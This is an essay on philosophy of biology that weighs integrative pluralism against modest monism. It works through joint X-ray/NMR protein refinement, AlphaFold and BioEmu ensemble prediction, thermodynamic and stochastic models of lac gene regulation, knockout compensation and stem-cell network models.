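In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of many aligned copies of the protein and shine X-rays through it. The protein's electrons scatter the rays into a pattern of spots. A computer uses the pattern to calculate a map of where the electrons are, and researchers fit atoms into the map. Lower-quality data can show the protein's overall shape, but fine detail requires good data. Hydrogen atoms scatter X-rays so weakly that researchers usually have to place them using chemical rules.

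NMR normally works on proteins in solution. Researchers put the sample in a strong magnetic field and record signals from the atomic nuclei, often those of hydrogen. Some signals depend on the distance between two nuclei, and others, called residual dipolar couplings, depend on the direction in which a bond points. These signals reveal local detail first, and researchers build the overall shape from many short distances and bond directions. They usually publish 20 to 100 shapes that fit the data about equally well.

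X-ray crystallography and NMR often give different structures for the same protein. Mitchell cites a 2010 comparison of 109 nearly identical proteins, which found the X-ray and NMR structures "on average, surprisingly dissimilar". The differences could come from errors, from features that each technique cannot detect, or from the crystal, which can hold a protein in a shape it rarely takes in solution.

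### Joint refinement

In joint refinement, a program starts from one structure and moves its atoms to make a combined score as low as possible:

score = chemistry + w₁ × (misfit to the X-ray data) + w₂ × (misfit to the NMR data)

The chemistry term rises when bond lengths and angles differ from the values chemists expect. The weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much each data set counts.

A low score alone does not prove that the experiments agree. Suppose the X-ray data put a bond at an angle of 10 degrees and the NMR data put it at 16, and each misfit is the square of the error. With weights of 2 and 1, and no chemical reason to prefer any angle, the score 2(x − 10)² + (x − 16)² is lowest at 12 degrees. The program returns 12 degrees even if no molecule ever had the bond at that angle.

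Researchers therefore need separate measures of fit. For X-rays they use the R factor, the sum of the differences between observed and calculated spot strengths divided by the sum of the observed strengths. They also set aside a random 5 percent of the spots, which the program never uses for fitting, and calculate the same ratio for those. This second ratio, called the free R, rises if the program forces atoms into places the crystal data do not support. For NMR they use the Q factor, the typical error in the predicted couplings divided by the typical size of the measured ones. Lower values are better for all three.

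In *Simultaneous use of solution NMR and X-ray data in REFMAC5*, Rinaldelli, Ravera and colleagues (2014) first refined each structure against the X-ray data alone and recorded the R factor, the free R and the bond distortions. They then added the NMR data and increased the weight of those data until the free R began to rise. A final Q below 0.2 indicated that one structure could fit the data from both experiments.

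The method worked well for part of MMP-1, a human enzyme. Adding the NMR data lowered Q from 0.414 to 0.160. Of the 393 measured couplings, the number that differed from their predicted values by more than 2 hertz fell from 133 to 30. The free R barely changed, from 0.264 to 0.267, and the protein's backbone moved by an average of 0.039 ångströms, a small fraction of the length of a chemical bond. Tiny changes, mainly in the directions of bonds to hydrogen, removed most of the disagreement, so the original crystal structure had no large errors. The crystallographic data had provided little information about those bonds.

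The fit improved less for calmodulin, a protein that binds calcium. Q fell only from 0.398 to 0.308, and 89 of 314 couplings still did not fit, compared with 94 before. Other researchers had found a good fit to the NMR data, but only by letting the structure move well away from the one in the crystal. Calmodulin's two halves can turn relative to each other in solution but are fixed in place in the crystal, so a single structure could not represent both samples.

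Schirò and colleagues later tried the procedure on four crystal forms of lysozyme, a protein from egg white. In two forms, Q fell from 0.231 to 0.139 and from 0.241 to 0.075 with little harm to the X-ray fit. In the third, Q fell to 0.125, but the program had to distort the bonds. In the fourth, Q fell only to 0.187 and the X-ray fit got worse, even though this crystal had the sharpest X-ray data of the four, at a resolution of 0.65 ångströms. Both failures probably occurred because the molecules in these crystals are packed more tightly and press on their neighbors. A very precise model of a protein in a crystal can therefore be a worse guide to the protein in solution than a less precise one.

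These tests are easier to pass than they seem. The researchers had excluded couplings from the most mobile parts of the proteins, where the crystal and solution structures are most likely to differ. The cross-validation is also one-sided. Researchers could hold out some NMR data and calculate a free Q, but *Overview of refinement procedures within REFMAC5* explains that they never do so in practice because NMR data sets contain too little redundancy. Agreement therefore means that one static structure can fit the less mobile parts of the protein in both samples.

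### Both models right?

Mitchell describes joint refinement in terms of sets. Each of the two techniques leaves a set of structures that fit its data. If the sets overlap, researchers keep only the overlap, which is smaller than either set and therefore more informative. If they do not overlap, the accurate structure may be in one set or in neither. She compares the techniques to sight and hearing, which can locate a bird better together than separately, although neither can replace the other.

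Mitchell and the structural biologist Angela Gronenborn first made the case for pluralism about proteins in 2017, in *After Fifty Years, Why Are Protein X-ray Crystallographers Still in Business?* About half a century earlier, John Kendrew had said in his Nobel lecture that biologists might, in the very long run, predict structures from sequences alone. Mitchell and Gronenborn explained that this had not happened because the number of possible shapes was too large for a computer to search, so programs needed known structures to narrow the search. Experimenters in turn used one structure to interpret the data for another. All the models were partial, and the relationship between them was "one of integration that maintains pluralism".

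Mitchell and Gronenborn's most contested example concerns two related human enzymes, A2 and A3G. Crystallographers had found that a shortened form of A2 assembled into a V-shaped group of four, and researchers inferred that A3G did the same. An NMR study of full-length A2 in solution then found no such group. Mitchell and Gronenborn concluded that the inference about A3G was no longer justified, and that A3G might resemble the NMR model of A2 or neither model. They also held that each model of A2 was right for the sample used in that experiment.

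Bolinska objects that this last conclusion does not follow. Different conditions can explain why two models differ, but one of them may still be wrong about its own sample. In 1950 Lawrence Bragg, Kendrew and Max Perutz considered twenty possible structures for the protein keratin and chose a wrong one because they had misread the X-ray data. Gronenborn's own work provides a more relevant example. Her group had published an NMR structure of part of a protein called ETS1, and a later crystal structure disagreed with it. This led to a re-examination, which found a mistake in the interpretation of the original NMR data. No one would have re-examined the data if everyone had assumed that both models were right in their contexts.

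Bolinska proposes modest monism in place of integrative pluralism. On this view, each protein in each physical and chemical context has one correct model, and models of the same protein in different contexts are compatible because the same biochemical causes are at work in all of them. So what Mitchell calls integration is, for Bolinska, extrapolation. Researchers infer that a protein, or part of it, folds the same way in one context as in another, and this inference can be wrong. Once they have the model they wanted, they need the others only to justify and check it. Bolinska contrasts this with research on honeybees, where a biologist may have to keep the separate models to see what each cause contributed.

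The crystallographers had used a shortened form of A2, and the missing part turned out to affect folding strongly. Her approach therefore leads to a better question, which is whether A3G contains a similar stretch. If it does, the crystal model is a poor guide to A3G, but the NMR model has not been discredited. Mitchell and Gronenborn treated the two models as equally doubtful guides, although there was a specific reason to doubt only the crystal model.

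Mitchell has since written that when models disagree, one of them is sometimes simply wrong, so she and Bolinska are closer than the 2017 example suggests. They still differ over what researchers should assume by default. The practice of joint refinement supports Bolinska's view. The program searches for one structure that fits both data sets, which makes sense only if the two samples might share a structure. When it fails, researchers look for a cause, such as the turning halves of calmodulin or the tight packing of lysozyme, rather than conclude that both models are right.

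But Bolinska's view risks becoming too easy to defend. The four lysozyme crystals contained the same protein and were studied with the same technique, so she has to count each crystal form as a separate context. If any two models that disagree can be assigned to different contexts, no disagreement could count against "one model per context". Her further claim, that the effects of context are usually weak and predictable, can still be tested.

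### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could test the two views by using X-rays and NMR, which also works on solids, on the same kind of crystal, so that only the technique differs. If both techniques passed every check and still gave irreconcilable structures, and biologists needed both structures to understand the crystal, Mitchell would have a strong case. Bolinska says she would reconsider her view if multiple models proved necessary for one structure in one context.

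A study of GB1, a small protein that binds antibodies, comes close to this design. Technology Networks' *Why Static Protein Structures Tell Only Part of the Story* describes how Lea Becker and colleagues used X-rays and NMR on solid samples, NMR in solution, and simulations to track how fast certain ring-shaped side chains flip. These side chains can flip only when the protein around them moves. Crystals can restrict movements that the protein makes freely in solution. This suggests that the difference comes from the sample rather than the technique, as Bolinska would expect, though a single small protein is limited evidence.

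Proteins that change shape are a harder test. Bolinska is right that a molecule has one structure at any moment, but biologists often need to know something else. Some drugs bind to pockets that are closed most of the time, so a chemist needs to know how often the pocket opens. That requires a model of the whole conformational ensemble. Wankowicz and Bonomi (2025) say in *From Possibility to Precision in Macromolecular Ensemble Prediction* that no single experiment can measure an ensemble in full atomic detail.

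The main obstacle is that most measurements are averages over millions of molecules. If two parts of a protein are 20 ångströms apart on average, they may always be 20 apart, or 10 apart half the time and 30 apart the other half. A second kind of measurement can rule out one of these possibilities, but many others will usually remain. Biologists therefore need several techniques, which Bolinska accepts, but it doesn't follow that several conformational ensembles are correct for the same sample. Her view is still tenable if "one model" may mean one conformational ensemble.

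Bolinska's argument is also about structure, while Mitchell's three models are about folding. A physicist who asks at what temperature a protein unfolds and a cell biologist who asks why it forms clumps are asking different questions about the same chain, and each must consider some causes that the other can ignore. Bolinska replies that all the causes are biochemical. That makes the models compatible, but no one has yet combined them into a single model that can be used to answer both questions, so Mitchell's pluralism is better supported here.

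### What AlphaFold changed

Mitchell and Gronenborn wrote shortly before researchers began to succeed at predicting protein structures from sequence. AlphaFold2, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to predict structures from amino-acid sequences and the sequences of related proteins, without searching through all the possible shapes. For many proteins, its predictions are nearly as accurate as experimentally determined structures. Wankowicz and Bonomi attribute the breakthrough partly to the Protein Data Bank, which supplied the training examples, and to a long-running competition that tested predictions against unpublished structures.

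The success therefore supports half of the 2017 argument. Prediction still depends on experiments, but it relies on decades of accumulated results and often requires no experiment on the protein in question. The success also supports Bolinska, because one structure predicted from a sequence could not match so many experiments if proteins folded very differently in different contexts.

Crystallographers still determine protein structures by experiment, but many now start from a predicted structure. An X-ray pattern lacks part of the information needed to calculate the electron density map, and a roughly correct starting structure can supply it. Korban, Mikhailovskii and colleagues report in *Using multiple computer-predicted structures as molecular replacement models* (2025) that AlphaFold2 provides a usable starting structure in about 90 percent of tests. They counted 224 structures in the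 Protein Data Bank solved this way by early summer 2023, and 2,142 two years later.

The same study shows how a starting model can influence the result. Korban and colleagues solved the structure of one small designed protein six times, each time starting from a different program's prediction. The starting structures differed from the final ones by up to 1.08 ångströms, but the six final structures were within 0.25 ångströms of one another. Most of the remaining difference between prediction and experiment came from a single point of contact between neighboring molecules in the crystal. However, the final positions of some side chains on the surface depended on the starting model. Each time, the electron map seemed to confirm the position, so a researcher who had used only one program would have seen no sign of this dependence.

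Korban and colleagues argue that this bias was harmless because, judging from simulations, the side chains really do take several positions. Treating the six structures as a group also improved the fit to the data, including held-out data. Their argument is reasonable for this protein. In general, though, when a prediction is used to interpret an experiment, the two are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

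### Proteins with more than one shape

AlphaFold does worse on proteins whose sequence can take more than one structure, including some that switch between entirely different folds. In a bacterial weapon called F7 pyocin, a segment of 163 amino acids changes from a bundle of coils to a three-sided prism when the weapon fires, and mutations that destabilize the prism make the weapon useless. Chakravarty and colleagues describe a survey suggesting that up to 5 percent of *E. coli* proteins may switch folds. That figure is itself a prediction, because the survey relied on CF-random, a method that gives AlphaFold2 random samples of related sequences so that it produces alternative shapes.

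Fold-switching does not refute modest monism, since a change in context often triggers the switch, but it limits the claim that context has only weak effects. If the estimate is right, that claim may hold for the great majority of proteins in *E. coli* and fail badly for a few percent.

Chakravarty and colleagues also give examples where similar sequences have different structures. Two forms of the human protein BCCIP share about 80 percent of their sequence, yet their structures differ by more than 10 ångströms. AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3 predict nearly the same structure for both. AlphaFold3's predictions often hardly change even when extensive changes to the sequence should disrupt the fold. Its predictions seem to reflect which shapes usually go with which families of sequences much more than the forces that hold a shape together. Chemists may therefore still need the chemical model to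 predict what a mutation will do.

Newer programs predict conformational ensembles directly. Researchers at Microsoft trained one of them, BioEmu, first on AlphaFold's predicted structures and then on 200 milliseconds of simulated protein motion, according to *AI-based Methods for Simulating, Sampling, and Predicting Protein Ensembles* (2025). They also used laboratory measurements of protein stability. BioEmu samples a protein's shapes much faster than a simulation could. The same review warns that programs tested on whether they find known movements may also predict movements that do not occur, and that the field has no agreed way of scoring these programs.

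Tests by other groups gave mixed results. *Aligning Protein Conformation Ensemble Generation with Physical Feedback* (2025) compared predicted flexibility with simulations from the ATLAS collection. The correlation was 0.46 for BioEmu, 0.10 for AlphaFold and 0.62 for the paper's own model, which the researchers had tuned with feedback from a physical energy calculation. Another program trained on ATLAS scored 0.59, so familiarity with these simulations may partly explain BioEmu's lower score. *Static Recovery Is Not Dynamic Stability* (2026) tested ten artificial proteins. It measured the contacts in a key region that a method shared with reference simulations, as a fraction of all contacts found by either. BioEmu scored 0.49, and a direct simulation starting from the designed structure scored 0.64.

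Microsoft's successor program handles several proteins at once, together with DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions. *BioEmu2* (Gastegger, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a single network that predicts static structures, samples conformational ensembles and predicts motion over time. Adding the molecules that the enzyme adenylate kinase works on shifted the program's predictions toward the enzyme's closed shape, as experiments would suggest. Its free energies differed from those in simulations of test proteins by an average of 0.7 to 1.2 kilocalories per mole. By the formula above, a typical estimate of how common a shape is would be wrong by a factor of roughly three to seven.

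That is accurate enough to distinguish a common shape from a very rare one, but not a pocket that is open 10 percent of the time from one that is open 30 percent of the time. For single proteins and protein complexes, BioEmu2 found only about half of the states in the simulations. The original BioEmu is still better on single proteins, probably because its training included the stability measurements. All of these scores measure agreement with simulations, which have their own errors.

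### Unification or integration?

BioEmu2 does not unify the three folding models, because it does not cover everything they do. Its training simulations included individual water molecules, so it reflects some of the effects that the chemical model describes, but its output contains no water. The simulations all ran at about room temperature and normal pressure, so the program cannot predict the effects of heating, which the physical model addresses. Users can add particular partners for a protein, but not the crowded interior of a cell.

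The network's training also does not fit Mitchell's idea of integration, in which the models remain distinct. Experimental structures, simulations and evolutionary information all shape the same network, and no one can afterward separate what each contributed. The closest match in her scheme is local theoretical unification, except that the network supplies predictions without a theory. Fehr's worry about merged models applies here, because when the network gets a protein wrong, researchers cannot easily tell whether the error came from the simulations or the experimental structures.

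Predictors guided by experimental data are much closer to integration. They resemble joint refinement, except that a learned predictor largely replaces the chemistry term. *Inverse problems with experiment-guided AlphaFold* (2025) describes a method that steers AlphaFold3 toward shapes that fit an electron map or a set of NMR distances. For the human protein NBR1, the map shows one stretch of the chain following two different paths, and the guided program reproduced both. For ubiquitin, a small, well-studied protein, AlphaFold3 alone gave shapes that were too rigid. Guided by NMR distances, it also matched separate measurements of how much the protein moves, a form of cross-validation.

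A very small amount of experimental data can greatly improve a prediction. Gastegger and colleagues' first prediction of a complex of 4,020 amino acids was off by 71.2 ångströms. When they gave BioEmu2 one point where two of the chains touch, the error fell to 5.0 ångströms. The network already had most of the information it needed to build the complex, and the contact point showed how the pieces fit together. Chakravarty and colleagues describe similar methods, such as AlphaLink2, which uses chemical links between nearby parts of a protein to guide its predictions.

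Learned predictors have thus changed which models biologists have to combine. To find the usual shape of an ordinary protein, biologists may now need only AlphaFold, where a decade ago they would have needed X-ray crystallography and perhaps NMR as well. But to understand how the protein behaves in a cell during a fever, they still have to add a physical model of the effect of heat and a biological model of the supply of chaperones, and check that neither effect violates the predictor's assumptions.

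## Gene regulation described in several ways

Cells control how much of each protein they make, largely by controlling how often they copy the protein's gene into messenger RNA (mRNA). Biologists use at least four kinds of mathematical model to describe this control. The four are more closely related than the three models of protein folding, because modelers can often derive one from another under stated conditions. Modelers can therefore check exactly where they agree.

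### One gene, four models

The best-studied case is a gene that the bacterium *E. coli* needs to digest lactose. An enzyme called RNA polymerase copies the gene after attaching to a stretch of DNA called the promoter. The lac repressor, a protein, can attach to an overlapping stretch called the operator, which leaves no room for the polymerase. This arrangement is common. Phillips, Belliveau and colleagues (2018) surveyed 156 *E. coli* promoters with one binding site for a repressor and none for an activator in *Figure 1 Theory Meets Figure 2 Experiments*.

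Suppose a cell contains ten lac repressors. Each has two heads that can bind DNA, as *Mapping DNA sequence to transcription factor binding energy in vivo* explains, so the cell has R = 20 heads.

In a Boolean model, every gene is either on or off. The rule here is that the gene is on only if the repressor is absent, so it is off. A modeler can write hundreds of such rules for a network in which nobody has measured the binding energies. But the rule leaves out all quantities, so it gives the same result for 2 heads as for 2,000.

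The thermodynamic model assumes that the promoter is in equilibrium and gives each of its possible states a weight. The empty promoter has a weight of 1, the promoter with a polymerase has a weight p, and the promoter with a repressor has a weight

x = (R/N) e^(−E/kT)

N is the number of other places on the bacterium's DNA where a head can sit, about 4.6 million, and E is the energy of binding to the operator relative to those places. The polymerase is at the promoter with probability p/(1 + p + x), and the model assumes that the cell makes mRNA in proportion to this probability. Biologists usually report the fold-change, which is expression with the repressor divided by expression without it, or (1 + p)/(1 + p + x). According to *Deciphering regulatory architectures of bacterial promoters from synthetic expression patterns*, p is typically about 0.04 and x about 8, so p makes little difference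 and the formula becomes

fold-change = 1/(1 + (R/N) e^(−E/kT))

If E is −13.9 kT, then x is about 4.7 and the fold-change is about 0.17. The gene is leaky, running at about 17 percent of its full rate when the Boolean rule has it switched off. The thermodynamic model leaves out time and differences between cells.

A rate equation adds time. Let m be the average number of mRNA molecules per cell, k the number an unrepressed gene makes per minute, f the fold-change and g the rate at which mRNA breaks down:

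dm/dt = k f − g m

The average settles where production equals loss, at m = kf/g. If k is 10 per minute and g is 1 per minute, the average settles at about 1.7 molecules. The equation also describes how the average changes before it settles. If the gene has been fully active and the repressors suddenly start working, the average falls from 10 to 4.8 after one minute and to 1.8 after five.

No cell contains 1.7 molecules, however. A stochastic model gives the probability of each whole number of mRNAs, and for that it needs to know how quickly repressors come and go, which the fold-change does not show. If they come and go very quickly, the numbers follow a Poisson distribution (the pattern of independent random events), and about 17 percent of cells have no mRNA. If they do so very slowly, the gene is blocked in about 83 percent of cells, which have none, while the rest have about 10 each.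 The average is 1.7 in both cases. The variance divided by the average, which biologists call the Fano factor, is 1 in the first case and about 9 in the second. In general it is

Fano factor = 1 + k(1 − f)/(g + s)

where s is the rate at which a free operator gains a repressor plus the rate at which an occupied one loses it.

Real repressors fall between these extremes. In 2014 Hammar, Walldén and colleagues timed single repressors in living cells (*Direct measurement of transcription factor dissociation excludes a simple operator occupancy model*). On average, a repressor stayed on its natural operator for 5.3 minutes, and an empty operator stayed free for 31 seconds. A gene that makes 10 mRNAs per minute when free would make about five in a typical free period and then none for about five minutes. The stochastic model can represent such bursts, but this simple form takes the number of repressors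 as given and leaves out cell growth, DNA replication and cell division.

### Where the models meet

The Boolean rule approximates the thermodynamic model when x is very small or very large. With the numbers above, expression falls to half at about four heads, so a modeler could call the gene "off" whenever a cell has more than four. But a single binding site makes a poor switch, because expression falls from 90 percent to 10 percent only as the number of heads rises 81-fold, from about 0.5 to 38. A cell with 20 heads is in the middle of that range.

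Mayo, Setty and colleagues (2006), in *Plasticity of the cis-Regulatory Input Function of a Gene*, found that the response of the natural lac gene, which has an activator and a repressor, lies between two logical rules. One is the textbook rule that the gene is on when lactose is present and glucose is absent (AND), and the other requires only that either condition holds (OR). They also measured 12 variants with mutations in the binding sites, and found that a few mutations were enough to turn the response into something close to a pure AND, a pure OR or a switch with a single input. One mathematical model with adjustable parameters described all the variants, so in this case the graded model covers the Boolean ones.

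The rate equation gives the exact average of the stochastic model as long as the fold-change is the same in every cell. It goes wrong when repressor numbers vary between cells, because fold-change is a nonlinear function of repressor number. Suppose half the cells have no repressor heads and half have 40. The average is still 20, but average expression is about 55 percent of the maximum, not the 17 percent that the formula gives for 20 heads. A modeler who knows only the average number of repressors can therefore be wrong about expression by a factor of three, even with a correct model of binding.

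The link between the thermodynamic model and the rate equation is less obvious. Phillips and colleagues wrote a more detailed model in which the polymerase binds at rate a, leaves at rate b and starts copying at rate r. The fold-change keeps the form 1/(1 + R/K), where K is the number of heads that halves expression, but K is larger than its equilibrium value by a factor of 1 + a/(b + r). From measurements of the lac gene, they estimated that the polymerase leaves the promoter not much faster than it starts copying, so its binding never reaches equilibrium, contrary to the thermodynamic model's assumption. But a is small compared with b + r, so the factor is close to 1 and the thermodynamic model's formula for the fold-change still holds. Phillips and colleagues caution that this conclusion depends on the steps and rates in their model.

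They also used the models to constrain one another. Stochastic models with two and three promoter states fit the measured mRNA distribution equally well, but only the three-state model, which represents the polymerase explicitly, could also match the thermodynamic model's average using the same binding energy. *First-principles prediction of the information processing capacity of a simple genetic circuit* (2020) uses the same requirement of equal averages to relate the repressor's binding and unbinding rates to its binding energy. This is integration in Mitchell's sense, because the models remain distinct while a number measured with one narrows the possibilities for the other.

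### Tests in the lac system

Biologists had to simplify the gene before they could test the formula. The natural lac gene has three operators, and a repressor can bind two at once and bend the DNA into a loop. In the 1990s Stefan Oehler and colleagues removed two operators and varied the strength of the remaining one and the number of repressors.

In *Quantitative dissection of the simple repression input–output function* (2011), Garcia and Phillips repeated the experiment with more precise measurements. They estimated E for each operator from a strain with a known number of repressors. They then used the formula to predict expression in the other strains, and to infer the number of repressors in a strain from its expression. They also counted the repressors separately with antibodies. The predictions agreed well with the measurements, and Phillips and colleagues report that different ways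 of measuring expression gave reasonably consistent results.

Researchers reused the same numbers in later experiments without refitting them. In one, they added decoy binding sites that lured repressors away from the gene, and in another, a chemical called an inducer, which makes repressors less likely to bind. *Tuning transcriptional regulation through signaling* (2017) extends the model to inducers by assuming that each repressor switches between an active and an inactive shape. Researchers fitted the extra parameters to one strain and used them to predict how the others would behave.

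The model's formula depends only on x, which also implies that very different strains should behave alike if they have the same x. Doubling the number of repressors, for example, should have the same effect as strengthening the binding by 0.69 kT. *The Energetics of Molecular Adaptation in Transcriptional Regulation* (2019) shows that 18 sets of measurements, with different operators, repressor numbers and inducer doses, fall close to a single predicted curve.

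These predictions are much stronger evidence than a good fit would have been. Phillips and colleagues fitted one strain's response to the inducer with a Hill function, a standard S-shaped curve, and the result was almost indistinguishable from the two-shape model's fit. But the Hill function's parameters have no separate meaning, so a researcher has to fit them again for each strain. The two-shape model's parameters describe the repressor and carry over to strains with more repressors or a weaker operator.

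Some of the model's idealizations are harmless. For example, it treats the 4.6 million other places on the DNA as identical, although their binding energies vary. Phillips and colleagues showed that if the energies follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the repressor behaves exactly as if every place had the energy μ − σ²/(2kT).

It is less certain that repression depends only on the time a repressor spends on its operator. Hammar and colleagues used this assumption to predict repression from their timings. For the natural operator, they predicted an 11.2-fold reduction in expression and measured 10.0 ± 1.3. For a stronger artificial operator, they predicted 21.2 and measured 29.7 ± 3.4. Their preferred explanation for the discrepancy is that the polymerase keeps the promoter out of equilibrium by starting to copy the gene. They also found that the fully active gene made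 mRNA 5.4 times faster next to the natural operator than next to the artificial one, so the operator's sequence affects more than repressor binding. Garcia, Boedicker and colleagues (2012), in *Operator Sequence Alters Gene Expression Independently of Transcription Factor Occupancy in Bacteria*, had reached a similar conclusion by measuring repression.

Both sets of results can be right. Garcia and Phillips estimated E from expression, whereas Hammar and colleagues observed binding directly. A change of only about 0.35 kT in E raises 21.2 to 29.7, so an E estimated from expression would compensate for the discrepancy, and the formula would still make good predictions for other numbers of repressors. The formula is therefore better supported as a way of predicting expression than as a description of what happens at the operator.

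There are also more obvious limits. Most of the successful tests came from one group of collaborators, who deliberately used the same strains and growth conditions throughout. Nobody has fully explained why the noise in expression differs between types of promoter. And for most *E. coli* genes, biologists do not yet know which proteins regulate them, so they cannot write down the formula for them.

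### Enhancers and chromatin

The model's assumptions fail more seriously for animal genes. Much of their regulation depends on enhancers, stretches of DNA that can affect a gene from hundreds of thousands of letters away and usually bind several proteins at once. The bacterial formula has no term for distance, and its list of three states would grow to thousands.

Animal DNA also wraps around proteins to form chromatin, which hides many binding sites and makes N hard to define. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, roughly 670 times as many as that of *E. coli*. If every position were available, a protein would need 6.5 kT of extra binding energy to find one site as reliably as the lac repressor does. But most positions are unavailable, and the available share differs between a liver cell and a neuron.

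The deeper problem is that animal cells use energy to unwrap DNA. A site on the DNA can be open or wrapped, with or without a regulatory protein bound to it, which gives four states. In equilibrium, the site cycles through these states equally often in both directions, and the binding energies alone determine how much time it spends in each. Enzymes that use energy to unwrap DNA can drive the cycle in one direction. The time spent in each state then depends on the rate of every transition, so two sites with identical binding energies may drive different levels of expression. Hammar and colleagues expect chromatin remodeling to add to the effects they saw in bacteria, although Uppsala University's *Detailed measurements in living cells challenges classic model for gene regulation* cautioned that it was unclear how far their finding extends to other genes and organisms.

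Thermodynamic models may still work for some animal genes, just as the lac formula worked despite a false assumption. Phillips and colleagues recommend checking the link between binding and expression system by system, which is what integrative pluralists would expect. The success in *E. coli* gives biologists a method for testing such models in animals, but it doesn't show whether the models will work there.

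### Knockouts that change nothing

The descriptions so far consider only the regulated gene, but genes in a network respond to one another. This complicates the usual way of finding out what a gene does, which is to disable it and see what changes. Mitchell treats these knockout experiments as an example of a general strategy of isolating each cause, measuring its effect and adding the effects together. She argues that this strategy often fails for living systems because they reorganize when they lose a part.

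Mitchell's evidence is that up to 30 percent of gene knockouts have little or no visible effect. As Boone explains in *Robustness and Modularity*, Mitchell distinguishes two ways an organism can cope with losing a gene. It may have a spare copy, which a researcher can find and disable too. Or the rest of the network may change how it works. The second possibility would violate modularity, a condition the philosopher James Woodward places on causal explanations, which requires that an experimenter can disrupt one causal relationship in a system while leaving the others intact. Mitchell concludes that complex systems call for new concepts of causation and new methods for studying it.

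The evidence is weaker than it looks, because an effect that seems to be missing may just not have been found yet. Boone cites a lower estimate of 10 to 15 percent. Researchers found nothing wrong with mice that lacked a particular receptor until they made some of them swim and noticed that these mice took much longer to dry. The German Mouse Clinic, which runs standardized tests on mice, examined more than 80 altered strains and found previously unknown effects in 95 percent of them.

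Evolution can also hide the effect of knocking out a gene. The Saccharomyces Genome Database's *New & Noteworthy* describes a study of 40 yeast strains in which the same gene had been knocked out independently. Fifteen had acquired further mutations that affected the same function. A researcher who studies one of these 15 sees a descendant that has adapted to the loss, not the original network with one gene missing.

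Still, some compensation is real. Lehner (2010), in *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast*, describes it as pervasive. His data suggest that it is partly a by-product of the need to withstand environmental changes and random fluctuations inside the cell.

Boone's main reply to Mitchell is that a model with feedback can represent compensation without giving up modularity. A small made-up network shows how. Genes A and B produce the same substance, and the cell normally has 10 units of it, of which A supplies 6 and B supplies 4. B responds to shortages according to the rule

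B's output = 4 + 9 × (10 − total)

When a researcher knocks out A, the total first falls to 4. B then increases its output until the total settles at 9.4. Losing a gene that supplied 60 percent of the substance has lowered the total by only 6 percent, so a researcher who measures only the final total might conclude that A does nothing. Yet B follows the same rule throughout, so the network is modular. The researcher could discover A's role by measuring early, holding B's output fixed or knocking out both genes.

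Boone's real example comes from Purkinje cells, neurons that help control movement by firing in bursts. In 2005 Andrew Swensen and Bruce Bean first used a fast-acting toxin to reduce the flow of sodium that drives the bursts. The cells kept firing because an opposing flow of potassium immediately fell by about half. The smaller sodium flow had changed the shape of the electrical pulse, and the potassium channels responded to the new shape as they always do. The model needs one more causal link, but its existing relationships have not changed.

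Swensen and Bean also studied mice that lacked a gene for one type of sodium channel. Their cells kept firing too, but this time because more calcium flowed in and the potassium flow became less sensitive to calcium. Boone argues that modularity holds here as well, since these changes are effects of the knockout. This reading is more strained, because the relationship between calcium and potassium had changed, which is what Mitchell meant by reorganization. To restore modularity, a modeler has to add a variable for whatever altered the relationship, which researchers had not yet identified.

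Mitchell is right that a knockout without an effect does not show that the gene has no role, and that adding up single knockouts can give a badly wrong picture. But her conclusion that biology needs a new concept of causation does not follow. Boone's approach gives researchers better guidance on what to do next, though it depends on knowing how quickly a system compensates. Boone concedes that if feedback acts faster than the instruments can measure, a modular system will look non-modular.

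Better network models are also hard to obtain. In *Causal Concepts Guiding Model Specification in Systems Biology*, Matthiessen argues that many modelers of gene networks do aim to predict the effects of interventions. If two genes are active at the same times, one may regulate the other, or a third may regulate both. Modelers therefore often turn to Bayesian networks, which use patterns among many genes to infer the direction of influence. But there are usually far more genes than measurements, and many networks fit the data about equally well. Standard Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, and compensation of the kind Boone describes is a loop. Modelers can get around this by treating each gene at each moment as a separate variable, but this requires measurements over time.

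### Two standards in stem-cell research

In research on the lac system, the same people built the models and ran the experiments. The philosopher Melinda Fagan studied stem-cell biology, where this was not so. Deulofeu and Suárez use the stem-cell example from her 2016 work against Mitchell. Stem cells can copy themselves or develop into specialized cells, and two communities explain this ability differently.

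Experimentalists identify the molecules that mark a cell as a stem cell and the genes active in it, partly because they want to control such cells for medical use. A smaller group of modelers builds abstract networks in which each node stands for a gene or its product. The pattern of activity across the nodes represents the state of the cell. Some patterns are stable and represent self-renewal, while others drift and represent the start of specialization. The modelers derive general conditions for moving from self-renewal to specialization, including the point at which a cell can no longer become every type of cell. They can do this without matching the nodes to actual genes.

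Experimentalists object that the networks don't correspond to real molecules, and modelers object that lists of molecules yield no general principles. Deulofeu and Suárez conclude that the two approaches cannot be integrated unless one side gives up its standard of explanation.

That shows only that integration has not been achieved. A standard of explanation is a view about what is worth knowing, and two people with different standards can still use each other's results. Integration would be impossible only if something in the models prevented their combination, for example if the abstract states matched no measurable pattern of gene activity. Deulofeu and Suárez do not argue this, and they accept that modelers interpret the nodes as genes.

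There is also a direct counterexample, a Boolean network of mouse embryonic stem cells that Sara-Jane Dunn and colleagues built from experimental data in 2014. It had 12 components, 16 interactions and three external inputs. They used it to predict how the cells would respond to untested combinations of genetic changes, and about 70 percent of the predictions were correct. The nodes were real genes, as experimentalists demand, and the predictions followed from the logic of the whole network. This does not satisfy everyone, since a network of 12 mouse components is not a universal principle. But it identified which combinations of genes a cell needs to remain a stem cell, which both groups wanted to know.

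### Predicting expression from DNA sequence

Another approach is to start from the DNA sequence and learn most of the mechanism from data. In bacteria, researchers have done this within the thermodynamic model. They measure how much each letter of an operator contributes to the binding energy, add up the contributions to get E for a new sequence, and put E into the fold-change formula. In the worked example, a mutation that weakens binding by 1 kT would raise expression from 17 percent to about 36 percent.

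Nobody has such a formula for human and mouse genes, so researchers train neural networks. Google DeepMind released one called AlphaGenome in June 2025, and Žiga Avsec and colleagues described it in *Nature* in January 2026. It takes in a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements along that stretch for many cell types and tissues, including gene expression, the openness of chromatin, the binding of regulatory proteins and how cells cut and join RNA. To estimate the effect of a mutation, a researcher runs the program on both versions of the sequence and compares the results.

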